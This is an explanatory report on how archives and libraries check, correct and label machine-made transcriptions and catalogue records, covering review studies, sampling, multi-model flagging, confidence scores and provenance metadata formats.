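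Whisper processed all 12 hours and 42 minutes of the interviews in five hours, about 1% of the estimated time for manual transcription. The five hours don't include time for corrections, which Wong and colleagues recommend spending on the passages that are not in English.

Accuracy also differs between speakers of the same language. Mei and colleagues found a word error rate 4.9 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjusting for age, education, pauses, background noise and other factors. In *Efficiency and Integrity*, Elam describes building a speech recognizer for accented English at the Japanese Cultural Center of Hawaiʻi, where some interviewees grew up speaking Japanese.

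### The American Archive of Public Broadcasting

The American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a joint project of the Boston broadcaster GBH and the Library of Congress, has worked with machine transcripts since 2015. The work began with a grant to test whether inaccurate transcripts would still make programs easier to find, according to a proposal published by IMLS, the US agency that funds museums and libraries. The archive later adopted Whisper and reported major improvements in accuracy and speed in *Whispering at any volume* (Code4Lib, 2024). It does not appear to have published an overall error rate.

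King, Mango and colleagues explain in *Outside the Black Box* why the archive relies on software. It has a grant to digitize 150,000 tapes in four years but only the equivalent of two full-time cataloguers. To describe every tape by hand, each cataloguer would have to finish about 75 per working day.

One collection consists of 8,000 records of Spanish-language radio from Puerto Rico. About 2,000 had only an identification number, and more than 4,000 had descriptions that did not match the recordings. Whisper misspelled words and invented text, especially over instrumental music. Even so, cataloguers could scan the transcripts to identify series and subjects, which made the transcripts more useful to them than the inventory the archive had received.

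Staff also use the transcripts to look for copyrighted performances and sensitive personal information before putting a recording online. Omissions are more dangerous here than in cataloguing, because a cataloguer can recognize a program from half its words, but if the software skips a private detail, staff could put it online without noticing.

For video, the archive gets names from the screen, because sound alone does not give their spelling. Software picks out frames with text, such as opening slates, captions and credits, and arranges them in a visual index for the cataloguer. The archive had made more than 34,000 of these indexes by early 2026. Each can also show a random sample of frames the software did not label, so that cataloguers can notice what it tends to miss.

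Volunteers correct the transcripts on a website called FixIt+. They listen to a program and edit individual lines, which other volunteers then approve or revise. A transcript counts as complete only when they reach consensus, according to Nextgov's *How the Library of Congress is using both AI and volunteers* (2026). Its reporter tried broadcasts from the 1960s and 1970s and found quite a few obvious mistakes within minutes.

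GBH Archives announced that volunteers and public media staff had corrected more than 2,000 transcripts by March 2024. The archive offered the public over 100,000 records that year, so most people who used a transcript were probably reading uncorrected machine text.

The reliability of a consensus correction also depends on who makes it. In Algee's *Fix-It+ Interview*, the archive's outreach manager, Meghan Sorensen, says that local names and dialect are best left to people who know them. The radio program To the Best of Our Knowledge reports in *How AI and Humans Together are Transcribing Every Episode of TTBOOK* that Yahoo invited employees around the world to correct the program's transcripts. Those employees can repair a garbled sentence, but three who agree on the spelling of an unfamiliar Wisconsin surname may all be guessing from its sound.

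### Narrator review and consent

Many oral historians let the person interviewed, whom they call the narrator, review the transcript. The Oral History Association's *Best Practices* (2025) tells interviewers to explain any review process and the plans for preservation and access before they record. The National Park Service's *Considering legal and ethical issues* describes transcript review as part of the interview process.

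When an archive runs software over thousands of old tapes, it creates transcripts that no narrator has reviewed, and many of those narrators have died. If the archive kept the full recording, a new machine transcript can also restore sentences that the narrator removed from the approved transcript.

StoryCorps, which records conversations between ordinary Americans, transcribes its interviews by machine and extracts search keywords from the transcripts, so a misheard word can become a search keyword. StoryCorps' *What if I find an error in my interview transcript?* warns that the transcripts have not been thoroughly checked for accuracy and should not be relied on as precise. Participants can hide or limit access to their interviews and transcripts, according to StoryCorps' *Transcripts and data privacy*, but this protects only those who know that a transcript exists.

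Transcription also raises questions of consent, which are separate from accuracy. The Oral History Association's *Statement on Ethics* (2025) requires interviewers to explain the risks of taking part, and a searchable transcript changes those risks. A remark about a neighbor, 50 minutes into a cassette, was once nearly private because someone had to visit the archive and listen that far to hear it. Now a search for the neighbor's name can find it. Narrators also differ in how much access they want to allow. In the New Zealand project, one chose to release the recordings only after death, and another wanted them open to everyone without further permission.

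Sending a recording to an online service also carries a risk, because the interviewer can no longer promise narrators sole control of it, according to an oral historian's University of Pittsburgh post. The historian, who has interviewed people who provided abortions in Colombia when doing so was illegal, considers manual transcription justified in such cases. Interviewers can also run transcription software on their own computers. Goskar's desktop machine transcribed seven minutes of audio in under two minutes. Boyd designed the Kentucky center's system, SpeakEZ, so that interviews would not become training material, according to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026).

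None of these precautions covers transcripts that listeners make themselves. Chrome's Live Caption feature can display a machine transcription of speech playing in the browser, whether or not the archive has published a transcript. A narrator cannot prevent this by hiding the official transcript while the recording stays public. If a listener copies and quotes the captions, the quotation comes from a text that the narrator never reviewed and the archive cannot correct.

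The Boston Public Library's *For narrators* says narrators may withdraw until the project is complete or the material becomes available. After that, an archive that wants to stop outside transcription can do little except restrict the audio, which would also prevent people who only want to listen from doing so.

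## How archives check machine text before they publish it

The narrator of an oral history can sometimes correct the transcript, but the clerk who kept the 1742 burial register is dead, so whoever publishes the text has to check it.

### Authenticity, reliability and accuracy

Archivists divide trustworthiness into several qualities. Much of their vocabulary comes from InterPARES, a long-running series of international research projects on electronic records. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) calls a record authentic if it is what it purports to be, and reliable if it can stand for the fact it is about. It defines accuracy as the degree to which a record's contents are correct and free of distortion.

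The 1742 page is authentic if it is the page the clerk kept and nobody has tampered with it. If the clerk misheard the widow's name, which was really Howett, the page would be inaccurate on that point but still authentic. A transcriber who silently wrote "Howett" would give her correct name but misreport what the clerk wrote.

*The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* makes reliability the exclusive responsibility of a record's creator, not its preserver. A transcription is a new text that the archive made or paid for, so by the same reasoning the archive should be responsible for its reliability. Another InterPARES framework, which InterPARES Trust quotes, bases judgments of reliability on the completeness of a document's form and the degree of control over the procedure that produced it. A machine transcription that is missing a margin and that nobody checked does badly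 on both criteria.

In *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, Duranti (2025) points out that existing legal frameworks don't treat an AI system as an author responsible for its actions. Duranti, who leads InterPARES, recommends that archives document the AI process, including which models they tested and how well those models performed.

A transcription is best thought of as an aid to access, like an index, while the original page remains the record. In *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, Colavizza and Jaillant (2026) tell archivists to preserve original files, file names and folder structures, and to make separate copies for AI tools. This protects the record, but errors in a transcription can still mislead readers who never open the original.

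### Whether flawed text is better than none

Some uses tolerate a lot of errors. According to CREATE, a digital humanities group in Amsterdam, a study of Dutch newspapers, journals and books at the National Library of the Netherlands found that topic modeling and document classification can work well on imperfect OCR. The library wanted to know whether it was worth redoing its OCR to raise the quality from 80% to 85%. One reason for caution is that in newspaper experiments by van Strien and colleagues, topics looked sensible even where OCR errors had changed them.

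In *Exploring AI uses in archives and special collections*, James (2025) reports on a working group run by OCLC, a library cooperative. One participant wanted AI transcripts "to be good, but not perfect", and human transcribers aren't expected to be perfect either.

James compares a volunteer's transcription of a document at the US National Archives with one made by software. The volunteer moved the name "Lily Doyle Dunlap" up to join the "Mrs." on another line, and wrote "[illegible]" where the software wrote "A". James considers neither transcription completely accurate. The volunteer's is more useful, though, because "[illegible]" gives a reader a reason to open the image.

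In the same discussion, the standard for library catalogues is stricter because identifying the wrong person gives users false information. The two standards are compatible because a search can still find a page with transcription errors through its other words, while a catalogue entry may have only one creator and one date.

Published errors can also make readers doubt accurate text. The University of Virginia Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the special collections department's concerns, along with inaccuracies "presented with unwarranted confidence". Flawed text still seems better than none for finding pages, though, when readers can open the image with one click.

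### Rules that institutions have adopted

American University Library (2025) has been piloting AI-generated descriptions of texts and images since August 2025. Under its policy, people review every title, description and subject. For other fields, staff check a representative sample and use the AI tool's confidence scores to choose what else to examine. Before using AI on a collection, they decide whether it is suitable, weighing privacy, donors' wishes, the volume of material, and the harm of wrong information against the benefit of access.

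The policy allows AI to fill in the creator, date and place, but does not name these among the fields that always get full review. In some collections, they may need full review more than the fields it does name. When Wise and colleagues tested ChatGPT, dates were among the worst errors, and a date is much harder to judge from the entry alone than a vague description is.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) requires human review and validation of everything that employees and contractors produce with its approved AI assistant, according to *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025). AI systems that help staff review records also need human validation. Neither rule means that someone has read each machine transcription in the public catalogue.

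Reviewing every record would be impractical at NARA's scale. The agency's inventory of AI uses lists a museum system that has generated tags and topics for about 2 million records, with no mention of a review step. At one minute per record, checking them would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. NARA is also running pilots that fill in descriptive fields, summarize topics and extract names, and it intends one of them for "billions of objects". Checking one billion at the same rate would take about 9,000 people a full year. According to James, NARA's volunteers already provide quality control on its AI-generated descriptions, but they can check only part of such a collection.

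In February 2026, the Archives and Records Association of the UK and Ireland published guidelines by Colavizza and Jaillant. The guidelines require archivists to review all AI-drafted titles, dates, summaries and keywords and to treat them as "non-authoritative suggestions". Archivists have no time to review the answers that an archive assistant gives live. For these systems, the guidelines call for clear links to the underlying records and tests of whether the system finds the right ones.

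The guidelines suggest measuring the share of AI drafts that archivists accept with minor edits. A high share could mean that the drafts are good or that the archivists have stopped reading closely. The guidelines also suggest having archivists rate the drafts' accuracy, which has the same weakness unless the archivists check the drafts against the records.

The Society of American Archivists is at an earlier stage. In *Establish the AI Task Force (AITF)*, Clemens, Diaz and colleagues (2026) argued that the society must set guidelines for AI in archival work. Its council approved a 15-member task force in March 2026, and the society began recruiting members that month (*Call for Volunteers*, 2026). The task force's charge (*AI Task Force*) allows six months for a statement of values and 22 months for best-practice guidance, including on description. Counting from March, the statement was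 due in September 2026 and the guidance is due in January 2028. The task force does not appear to have published either.

### What is known about practice

Written policies don't show how much checking archives actually do. *Automatic Text Recognition in Cultural Heritage Institutions. Survey Results* (Vavassori, 2025) describes data from a British Library survey of cultural heritage institutions. The survey covered how institutions had built text recognition into digitization, which tools and standards they used, and their views on ethics and sustainability. The questions were in English, and the library's publicity channels and existing contacts influenced who answered, so the answers are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

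Most participants in the OCLC group, drawn from a few institutions, were experimenting with whatever AI tools their parent institution already licensed, and these did not scale up to regular production. One participant found that software handled speech in a single language well but not singing or mixed languages, and used this finding to sort recordings before transcription. Such sorting takes little effort and prevents some of the worst text from being produced.

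Nockels (2026) writes in *Mapping Stakeholder Tension in Automatic Text Recognition (ATR) Practice* that libraries also lack data for evaluating text recognition, and that transcriptions are continually edited. A check therefore applies only to the version checked. If an archive later runs a new model over the same pages, it has to check the new output.

### How well people catch fluent errors

Requiring a person to review everything works only as well as reviewers catch errors. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors check AI drafts before anyone acts on them. The PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained planted errors, and the physicians could edit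 each reply before sending it.

They sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix it adequately, according to an epocrates summary. Three quarters of them still considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

Other studies found better results. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Speech software often produces nonsensical phrases, which may be easier to spot than a mistake in a polished reply. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft.

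Less experienced checkers may also miss more errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error is only weak evidence, but the possibility is relevant to archives because many have students and volunteers do the checking.

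Time pressure makes correction harder. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested groups of people who corrected a machine transcript while the video was playing. They lowered the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two thirds of the errors remained. The study compared four ways of dividing the work and found no significant difference between them. Fifteen participants said they had trouble following the video after making a correction. An archive's reviewers can pause the recording, but anyone who has checked a long tape will recognize the problem.

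Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A reviewer who sees "Hewitt" in the machine's transcript before looking at the faded name in the image already has an answer in mind. Reading the name from the image first would avoid this, but it would take nearly as long as transcribing it.

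None of these studies tested archivists. An archive could run its own test by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did. If it changed 50 surnames in a batch and its reviewers restored 20, it would know that they were probably missing more than half of the real errors of that kind. (It would then have to put the other 30 right.)

### Random samples

When an archive can't review everything, it can check a random sample to estimate how many errors the whole collection contains. Suppose it compares 300 random entries from an index of a million with the page images and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The archive can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 10,000 errors in the full index.

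A shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. The last column shows the result if the checkers notice only half of the errors in the text they check.

| Random entries checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible errors in a million entries | The same, if checkers miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 200 |

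If an archive checks 300 entries and finds three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

The calculation assumes that the archive picks each entry separately. Picking 30 pages and checking ten entries on each is quicker, but entries on the same page share a clerk and a scan. If errors always ruined whole pages, 30 clean pages would only rule out error rates above about 10%.

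A random sample can also miss problems in a small part of the collection. If 2% of the entries come from a water-damaged volume, a sample of 300 will include only about six of them. Archives usually address this by sampling separately by volume, clerk or decade. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues consider it hard to get a representative sample of the Berlin State Library's digitized books, which span more than five centuries, because their typefaces, layouts and image quality vary so much.

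Sampling doesn't correct errors outside the sample. An archive that finds a 1% error rate still has to decide whether to publish, and for that it needs a maximum acceptable error rate set in advance. James's working group saw a need for such benchmarks but found few studies comparing the error rates of AI and professional cataloguers.

### Comparing the output of several models

If two models transcribe a word differently, at least one of them is wrong. Humphries used this fact in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* to decide which words a person should check. In a test on the English handwriting described earlier, a program compared a baseline transcription by Gemini 3 Pro with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and flagged every place where either differed from the baseline.

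| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Words in the transcription | 10,060 |
| Errors in the baseline, ignoring capitals and punctuation | 139 |
| Places flagged for review | 374 |
| Flagged places that were real errors | 106 |
| Errors that nobody would have reviewed | 33 |

Reviewing about 4% of the text found 76% of the errors. After correction, the word error rate was 0.33%, or about two errors in every three pages. Of the flags, 268 were false alarms, so the reviewer had to keep the baseline text unchanged for nearly three out of four flags. The reviewing in this test must have been close to perfect, since only the 33 unflagged errors remained. People who can't read the handwriting well would do worse.

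Humphries previously had a second model correct the first one's text using the image. This helped with older models such as GPT-4o, but the newest ones tend to add as many errors as they remove, as the break-even formula predicts for text that is already nearly clean. Flagging works better because the second and third models don't change the text, and a person settles each disagreement by checking the image.

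The method can't find an error that all the models share. The three models made the same mistake 33 times in 10,060 words. If their mistakes had been independent and about equally frequent, all three would have gotten the same word wrong only about once in 380,000 words. Faded ink is hard for every model, and the three also modernized some of the same spellings.

Another third of the shared errors involved things like page numbers and damaged words, where the issue was often how to mark illegible text, such as "pow[er]" or "pow". The rest included five small deletions, two insertions and three misread dates or numbers. Humphries regards the remaining errors as insignificant, and for reading a letter they mostly are. But three misread dates or numbers in 50 pages would mean about 1,200 in a 20,000-page project. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the real figure could be anywhere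 from about 250 to 3,500.

The choice of models also matters, because two models from the same company probably share more errors than models from different companies. A reader who commented on the post had found no other model that matched Gemini on Polish handwriting, so could only compare two versions of Gemini.

### Confidence scores

Many recognition programs give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. Using these scores takes the least extra work of any check, because the program already produces them. Bubula and colleagues compared the scores with actual word error rates on three sets of pages transcribed by Tesseract. Higher confidence went with fewer errors in all three sets, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

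The same confidence score can correspond to very different error rates, however. Bubula and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results, and on those lines an average confidence of 0.80 corresponds to about 6% of words wrong in two of the sets and 24% in the third. The third set was processed with a different Tesseract model, and they note that scores from the two models are not directly comparable. An archive therefore has to calibrate the scores against ground truth each time it changes its software.

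The researchers then applied the second Tesseract model to almost five million pages. Average confidence rose from 0.67 for fifteenth-century books to 0.88 for twentieth-century ones, and was 0.785 overall. If the model's confidence relates to its error rate across the collection as it did on the test pages, about 27% of the words are wrong. This estimate is rough because confidence explained only about 65% of the variation in error rates on those pages. Still, a library can use the confidence scores to decide which books to transcribe again first.

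Using a confidence score to decide which items need no review is riskier. James reports that one institution did this for AI-generated metadata, and gives 70% as an example threshold. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, nearly three in ten of the items just above that threshold would be wrong.

Generative models can also give a high score to a word that nothing on the page supports. In the earlier example of a blotted surname, "Hewitt" would pass a 70% threshold. A missing line has no score, because the software produced no words for it.

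### Names, dates and missing lines

Reviewers with limited time can concentrate on the most important words. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, a study of the British Library's nineteenth-century newspapers, recommends measuring the accuracy of "significant words" as well as overall character and word accuracy. The higher error rates for names and dates in the Uruguayan tests support this approach.

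If 25 of the 250 words on the burial page are names or dates, checking only those against the image would cover a tenth of the text and catch both "Hewitt" and "1712". The automatic plausibility checks described earlier can reduce this work further, but a person would still need to check "Hewitt".

When a name recurs across a catalogue, software can also check whether two entries refer to the same person. James reports that when Yale University's system judged that two catalogue headings referred to the same person, it was right 99% of the time. This precision figure doesn't measure how many true matches the system missed.

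Checking the names in a transcription won't reveal a name that was left out, and using a second AI model as the reviewer doesn't solve this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models a transcript of a medical consultation and asked them to score two versions of the doctor's note, one complete and one with a planted flaw. When the flaw was added or altered content, the eight designs they tried scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50 to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Different wording, repeated votes and automatically improved prompts did not make the models useful for finding omissions in single notes.

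People don't seem to be worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught both at about the same rate, but found only a quarter to a third of each. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes, and another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Neither version worked when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

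An archive could adapt this by having someone list the names, dates and marginal notes from the page image before looking at the transcription. A model could make the list instead, but it would work from an image rather than a clean text. If the model skipped the margin of the 1742 page, "pauper" would be missing from both the list and the transcription, so the check would miss the omission.

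## Marking which text a machine produced

An archive that has checked one page in a hundred needs to show users which pages it checked. When a better model comes out, the archive also needs to know which transcriptions the old model produced. Both depend on provenance data stored with the text. Several formats can hold this data, but institutions fill them in differently, and the data is often lost when the text moves to another system.

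### What a mark should record

The speech recognition working group of AI4LAM, a network of people who use AI in libraries, archives and museums, has drafted a list of provenance fields. King (2025) asked for comments on the list in *Feedback requested* and gave the example of a transcript from Whisper. A user would want to know which Whisper model produced it, with what settings, whether a person had corrected it, and according to what conventions.

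For a page of handwriting, the list should also include the image file, the date and the confidence scores. The exact file matters because archives often keep several copies of a scan, and the software may have worked from a small one made for the web. The tool's version is needed to interpret the confidence scores and to find everything else that a faulty version produced. The prompt shows whether anyone told the model to keep the old spelling.

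Here is an invented history of one line from the 1742 burial register, where the clerk wrote "Mary Hewett, widdow, of the Mill".

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Mary Hewctt, widdow, of the Mill | Mary Hewitt, widow, of the Mill | Mary Hewett, widow, of the Mill |
| Made by | Handwriting recognizer 4.2 | Language model 1.1 | Volunteer 318 |
| Date | 12 March 2025 | 3 June 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
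| Worked from | Line 14 of the page image | First version only | Second version and the image |
| Instructions or settings | Model for English hands, 1650–1800 | Correct misreadings, keep old spelling | Check surnames |
| Confidence in the surname | 0.58 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Checked by a person | No | No | Surname only |

The third version has the right name but gives "widow" where the clerk wrote "widdow". A short mark such as "AI-generated, reviewed by a person" would be true but would suggest that the volunteer had approved "widow". The full history shows that the language model changed the word against instructions and that nobody compared it with the page. It also preserves the first version, so a historian can recover "widdow".

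The confidence score of 0.58 applies to "Hewctt". If a program replaces the word with "Hewitt" but keeps the number, "Hewitt" will appear with a score that no model calculated for it.

An archive can avoid the waste of storing all this for every line by describing each run of the software once and giving each line a short reference to that description. Only the exceptions, such as the volunteer's correction, need their own entries.

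Researchers call information about a process "paradata". Huvila (2025), in *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, warns that people who make data tend to document technical facts that are easy to collect, while people who reuse it want whatever helps them understand it. In the example, the version numbers are easy to record automatically, but explaining why the archive ran the correction takes more thought. If the archive wanted a modern reading text, the prompt was a mistake but the word "widow" isn't.

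Huvila suggests describing what the AI was supposed to change, because nobody can predict every later use of the data. Documentation of everything would be expensive to preserve and hard to search. Huvila also doubts that any single standard could capture all the information relevant to humanities research.

### Where the marks can go

In November 2025, Mia Ridge of the British Library asked colleagues elsewhere whether a shared way of recording AI use was emerging. *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?*, Ridge's February 2026 post on the blog Open Objects, reproduces the discussion. The only other contributor, Stephen McConnachie, knew of no established or emerging standard. However, the information could be recorded in plenty of places.

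| Format | What it can record | What it can mark |
|---|---|---|
| ALTO, for OCR text | Software, version, date and settings; position and confidence of words | Software for a page, confidence for a word |
| TEI, for scholarly editions | Source, revisions, competing readings, responsibility and certainty | A whole text, a line or a word |
| PREMIS, for digital preservation | Events in a file's history, and the people or programs involved | Usually a file |
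| MARC field 588, for library catalogues | A note in ordinary words | A catalogue record |
| MARC field 883 and subfield 7 | How a piece of catalogue data originated | A field or part of one |
| WebVTT with a FADGI header, for transcripts | Source file, creator, date and language | A file |
| C2PA content credentials | A signed account of a file's origin and changes | Usually a file |

ALTO files are probably the most practical place for line-by-line marks on scanned pages, because many OCR programs already produce them. ALTO can mark a word, line or block as manually corrected, though this yes-or-no value doesn't record who corrected it or when. An archive could accurately mark "Hewett" as corrected and leave "widow" unmarked.

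TEI can express the whole history in the table. Its header describes an entire text, and TEI's *Transcriptions of Speech* includes the transcript's source among the details to give there. Single elements can have attributes for responsibility and certainty. OpenStemmata, a project on the family trees of manuscripts, lists both attributes in its TEI specification. An editor could therefore keep "Hewctt", "Hewitt" and "Hewett" side by side and credit each to its source. Few archives could do this by hand for millions of lines, but software could write much of the markup.

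PREMIS is better suited to the history of files. It could record that a language model processed the register's transcription on 3 June and that a volunteer edited it on 9 November, but changes to individual words would normally be recorded in another format.

Timed captions for recordings are usually stored in a WebVTT file, which is plain text. FADGI, a group of US federal agencies, had often found such files without any information on their origin. Its *Guidelines for Embedding Metadata in WebVTT Files* (2024) strongly recommend seven entries at the top of the file: type, language, responsible institution, identifier of the recording, exact source file, creator and creation date. The creator can be a person, a contractor or a program.

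None of the seven entries covers the model's settings or a human check. An institution can add these in an optional entry for local use, and FADGI's example includes "[quality control] true". But each institution sets its own rules for local entries, so "true" could mean that someone listened to the whole recording or that someone confirmed the captions would play. It also applies to the entire file, so a reader can't use it to tell a corrected sentence from an invented one.

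In MARC, the format of most library catalogues, cataloguers can mark machine-produced text with readable notes or precise codes. OCLC's *2025 AskQC office hour member Q&A* (2025) recommends field 588 because cataloguers already use it and the public can see it. Field 883 can record more detail, including the method, date and a confidence value, but might not work in every local system. Subfield 7 can record the origin of a single field, such as the summary, but its codes are hard to read and to enter by hand.

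C2PA is designed to reveal tampering. Software attaches a statement to a file about its origin and edits, which can include the use of AI. It then cryptographically signs the statement together with a digital fingerprint of the file. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. An archive could sign its scan of the 1742 page so that a family historian who received a copy could confirm that nobody had since used AI to sharpen the surname.

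A signature on the transcription would establish less. It would confirm that the archive issued the text, but the name "Hewitt" would still be wrong. The credential is also attached to the file, so it would be lost if someone pasted a sentence into an email.

Cultural institutions are still working out how to use these methods. The white paper *Call to Action CAP for LAMs* (2026) calls for research, partnerships and efforts to influence software companies. The Library of Congress' *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that white paper as a snapshot of the issues in early 2026.

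### Marks in use

The US National Archives has one of the simplest marks. According to its *Attribution Type* page, staff and partners can publicly label tags, transcriptions, translations and some other contributions as machine-generated. In the page's example, the pension file of Aaron Burr has machine-generated tags including "Divorce" and "Bounty Land Case of Ann Sanders". The label shows that software suggested these tags, but not which software, when it ran, its confidence level, or whether anyone checked the result.

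The field allows 100 characters, enough for an entry such as "Recognizer 4.2, 2025-03-12; corrector 1.1, 2026-06-03; surname checked 2026-11-09", which takes 81. The label is optional, so a transcription without one could still be machine-produced.

A program from Axiell, which makes software for managing collections, finds names in catalogue descriptions, matches them to Wikidata, and adds a disclaimer to each resulting keyword. In the sample that Ridge quotes, the disclaimer includes the field and position of the name (characters 66 to 71), its type (a person), a confidence score of 97.85%, and the date and time of the job to the second. It does not include the model's name or any mention of a human check.

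The disclaimer identifies the name by its character position, so if someone adds a word near the start of the description, characters 66 to 71 will no longer contain the name unless the program updates the disclaimer. If an earlier step misread the name, a match to the wrong family can still have a high score.

Some marks identify the kind of work a tool did. The *Field guide* to one collection of speech recordings has separate fields for human transcribers and AI tools. It also has separate codes for software that divided the recording into speaking turns and software that transcribed the words. The separate codes are useful because the two kinds of software make different mistakes.

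Software companies do not always supply the information needed to mark machine-produced text well. When Ex Libris began using AI to enrich ebook records in 2024, it said in *AI Bibliographic Records Enrichment* that it would not specify which AI engine had produced the data, and that it had no plans to show whether a person had reviewed it. The company discloses somewhat more about its newer cataloguing assistant. *The AI Metadata Assistant in the Metadata Editor* names the model in use as of May 2026, a version of GPT-4.1, but warns that models may change. A cataloguer can't learn from that page which model worked on a record from an earlier year.

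Ex Libris sensibly marks a summary as AI-generated even when the assistant copied the publisher's description from an image, because copying may introduce changes.

Institutions may now be closer to having a shared list of fields. King (2026) announced in *Transcript Provenance Metadata Elements, version 1.0* that the AI4LAM group had published its finished list on July 10, 2026, after 18 months of open drafting. The group designed it for transcripts and similar texts derived from recordings, often by AI. While the list was still a draft, King told Ridge that almost all of it also seemed to apply to OCR and handwriting recognition. However, institutions and software companies may not adopt it.

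### Whether to remove a mark after review

In WorldCat, OCLC's shared library catalogue, an AI note mainly shows that no cataloguer has checked the record. OCLC tells libraries to include a note such as "Record generated by AI on May 21, 2024" until a cataloguer reviews the record with the item in hand. That cataloguer may then delete the note. OCLC gives the same advice for AI statements in subfield 7, but libraries may keep either mark in their own catalogues.

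Harvard's *Alma AI metadata assistant DRAFT* follows this approach. Its first step for preparing a record to share with WorldCat is to remove the AI tool's note, its third is to verify every element the AI added, and its last is to delete a separate code that blocks the record from WorldCat. If a cataloguer stopped after the first step, the code would still keep the record out of WorldCat. But Harvard publishes records in its own catalogue unless staff suppress them, so readers there could see an unverified record without the note.

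The Harvard page is also inconsistent about what a mark means. It treats an AI statement on a summary as a sign that nobody has verified the record, but lets cataloguers leave that statement in place after review. Harvard labels the page a draft and the sharing steps "under review", and does not appear to have published a final version.

There is a reasonable case for removing the marks once a cataloguer has compared every field with the book. The cataloguer has then taken responsibility for the record, and a permanent AI note could make readers distrust good work. Bryant and Dortmund, reporting on an OCLC working group, describe the question as unsettled. The group asked when AI output becomes simply "cataloger-reviewed content", much as a record copied from another library becomes part of the local catalogue.

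But once libraries delete marks, a record without one may have involved no AI, AI output that someone reviewed, or AI output that the library never disclosed. OCLC does not block AI-generated data from WorldCat and acknowledges that libraries can add such data without indicating it. When a member asked how many records were entirely AI-generated, OCLC replied that it had not tried to find out and that the varied wording of the notes would make a full list difficult to compile.

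Removing the note also assumes that the review caught the errors. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors, and cataloguers may miss some too. If a library later discovers that a model often confused two authors with the same name, it will want to recheck the reviewed records as well.

Adding "reviewed by a cataloguer, 9 November 2026" to the note would be better than deleting the note. Readers would get the same reassurance, and the library would keep the history. Ex Libris partly preserves that history by recording AI use in Alma's version history and reports as well as in the note. This helps the library that made the record, but a library that receives only the exported catalogue entry won't have Alma's version history or reports.

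### How marks get lost

Copying text is the easiest way to lose the marks that show a machine produced it. A researcher who pastes "Mary Hewett, widow, of the Mill" into a family tree gets only the words. Similarly, a program that converts an ALTO file to plain text for a search engine drops the word positions, confidence scores and software version.

Aggregation causes further losses. A portal that combines records from hundreds of institutions has to fit them into a common set of fields, which may have no equivalent for the local field where an institution stores its marks. If each of four transfers preserves 90% of the marks, only about 66% remain at the end (0.9⁴), even if all the text survives.

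Some enriched data never reaches the catalogue. *Closing the loop* (2024), a British Library survey, collected 63 responses about projects that had used volunteers, machine learning or both to improve collection data.

| Could the project load its data into the collection system? | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Yes, both new and updated records | 20% |
| New records only | 8% |
| Updated records only | 6% |
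| Partly, for various reasons | 8% |
| No | 22% |
| Still planning or hoping to | 21% |

The survey says that most projects could load at least some data, but their shares add up to only 42%. They are a majority only of the projects that had already succeeded or failed. Barriers to loading data included missing technical skills, too little staff time, poor data, institutional politics, the limits of formats such as MARC, and systems that could not accept outside transcriptions. The researchers had expected the software to be a major factor, but found that skills, resources and working relationships mattered as well.

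These are early figures, and 43% of the responses concerned volunteer projects without AI. Still, the obstacles are probably similar, because a collection system that can't accept a volunteer's transcription will have trouble with a machine's. The survey also found that systems varied widely in whether they could show staff or the public which records had been enriched.

If a catalogue system rejects corrected text, the catalogue keeps the old errors. If it accepts the text but drops the marks showing which parts a machine produced, the catalogue may improve, but nobody can then tell the machine's work from people's. Most systems can store a web address, so a link to the page image and version history may survive where a set of special fields would not.

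### What archives can do with marks

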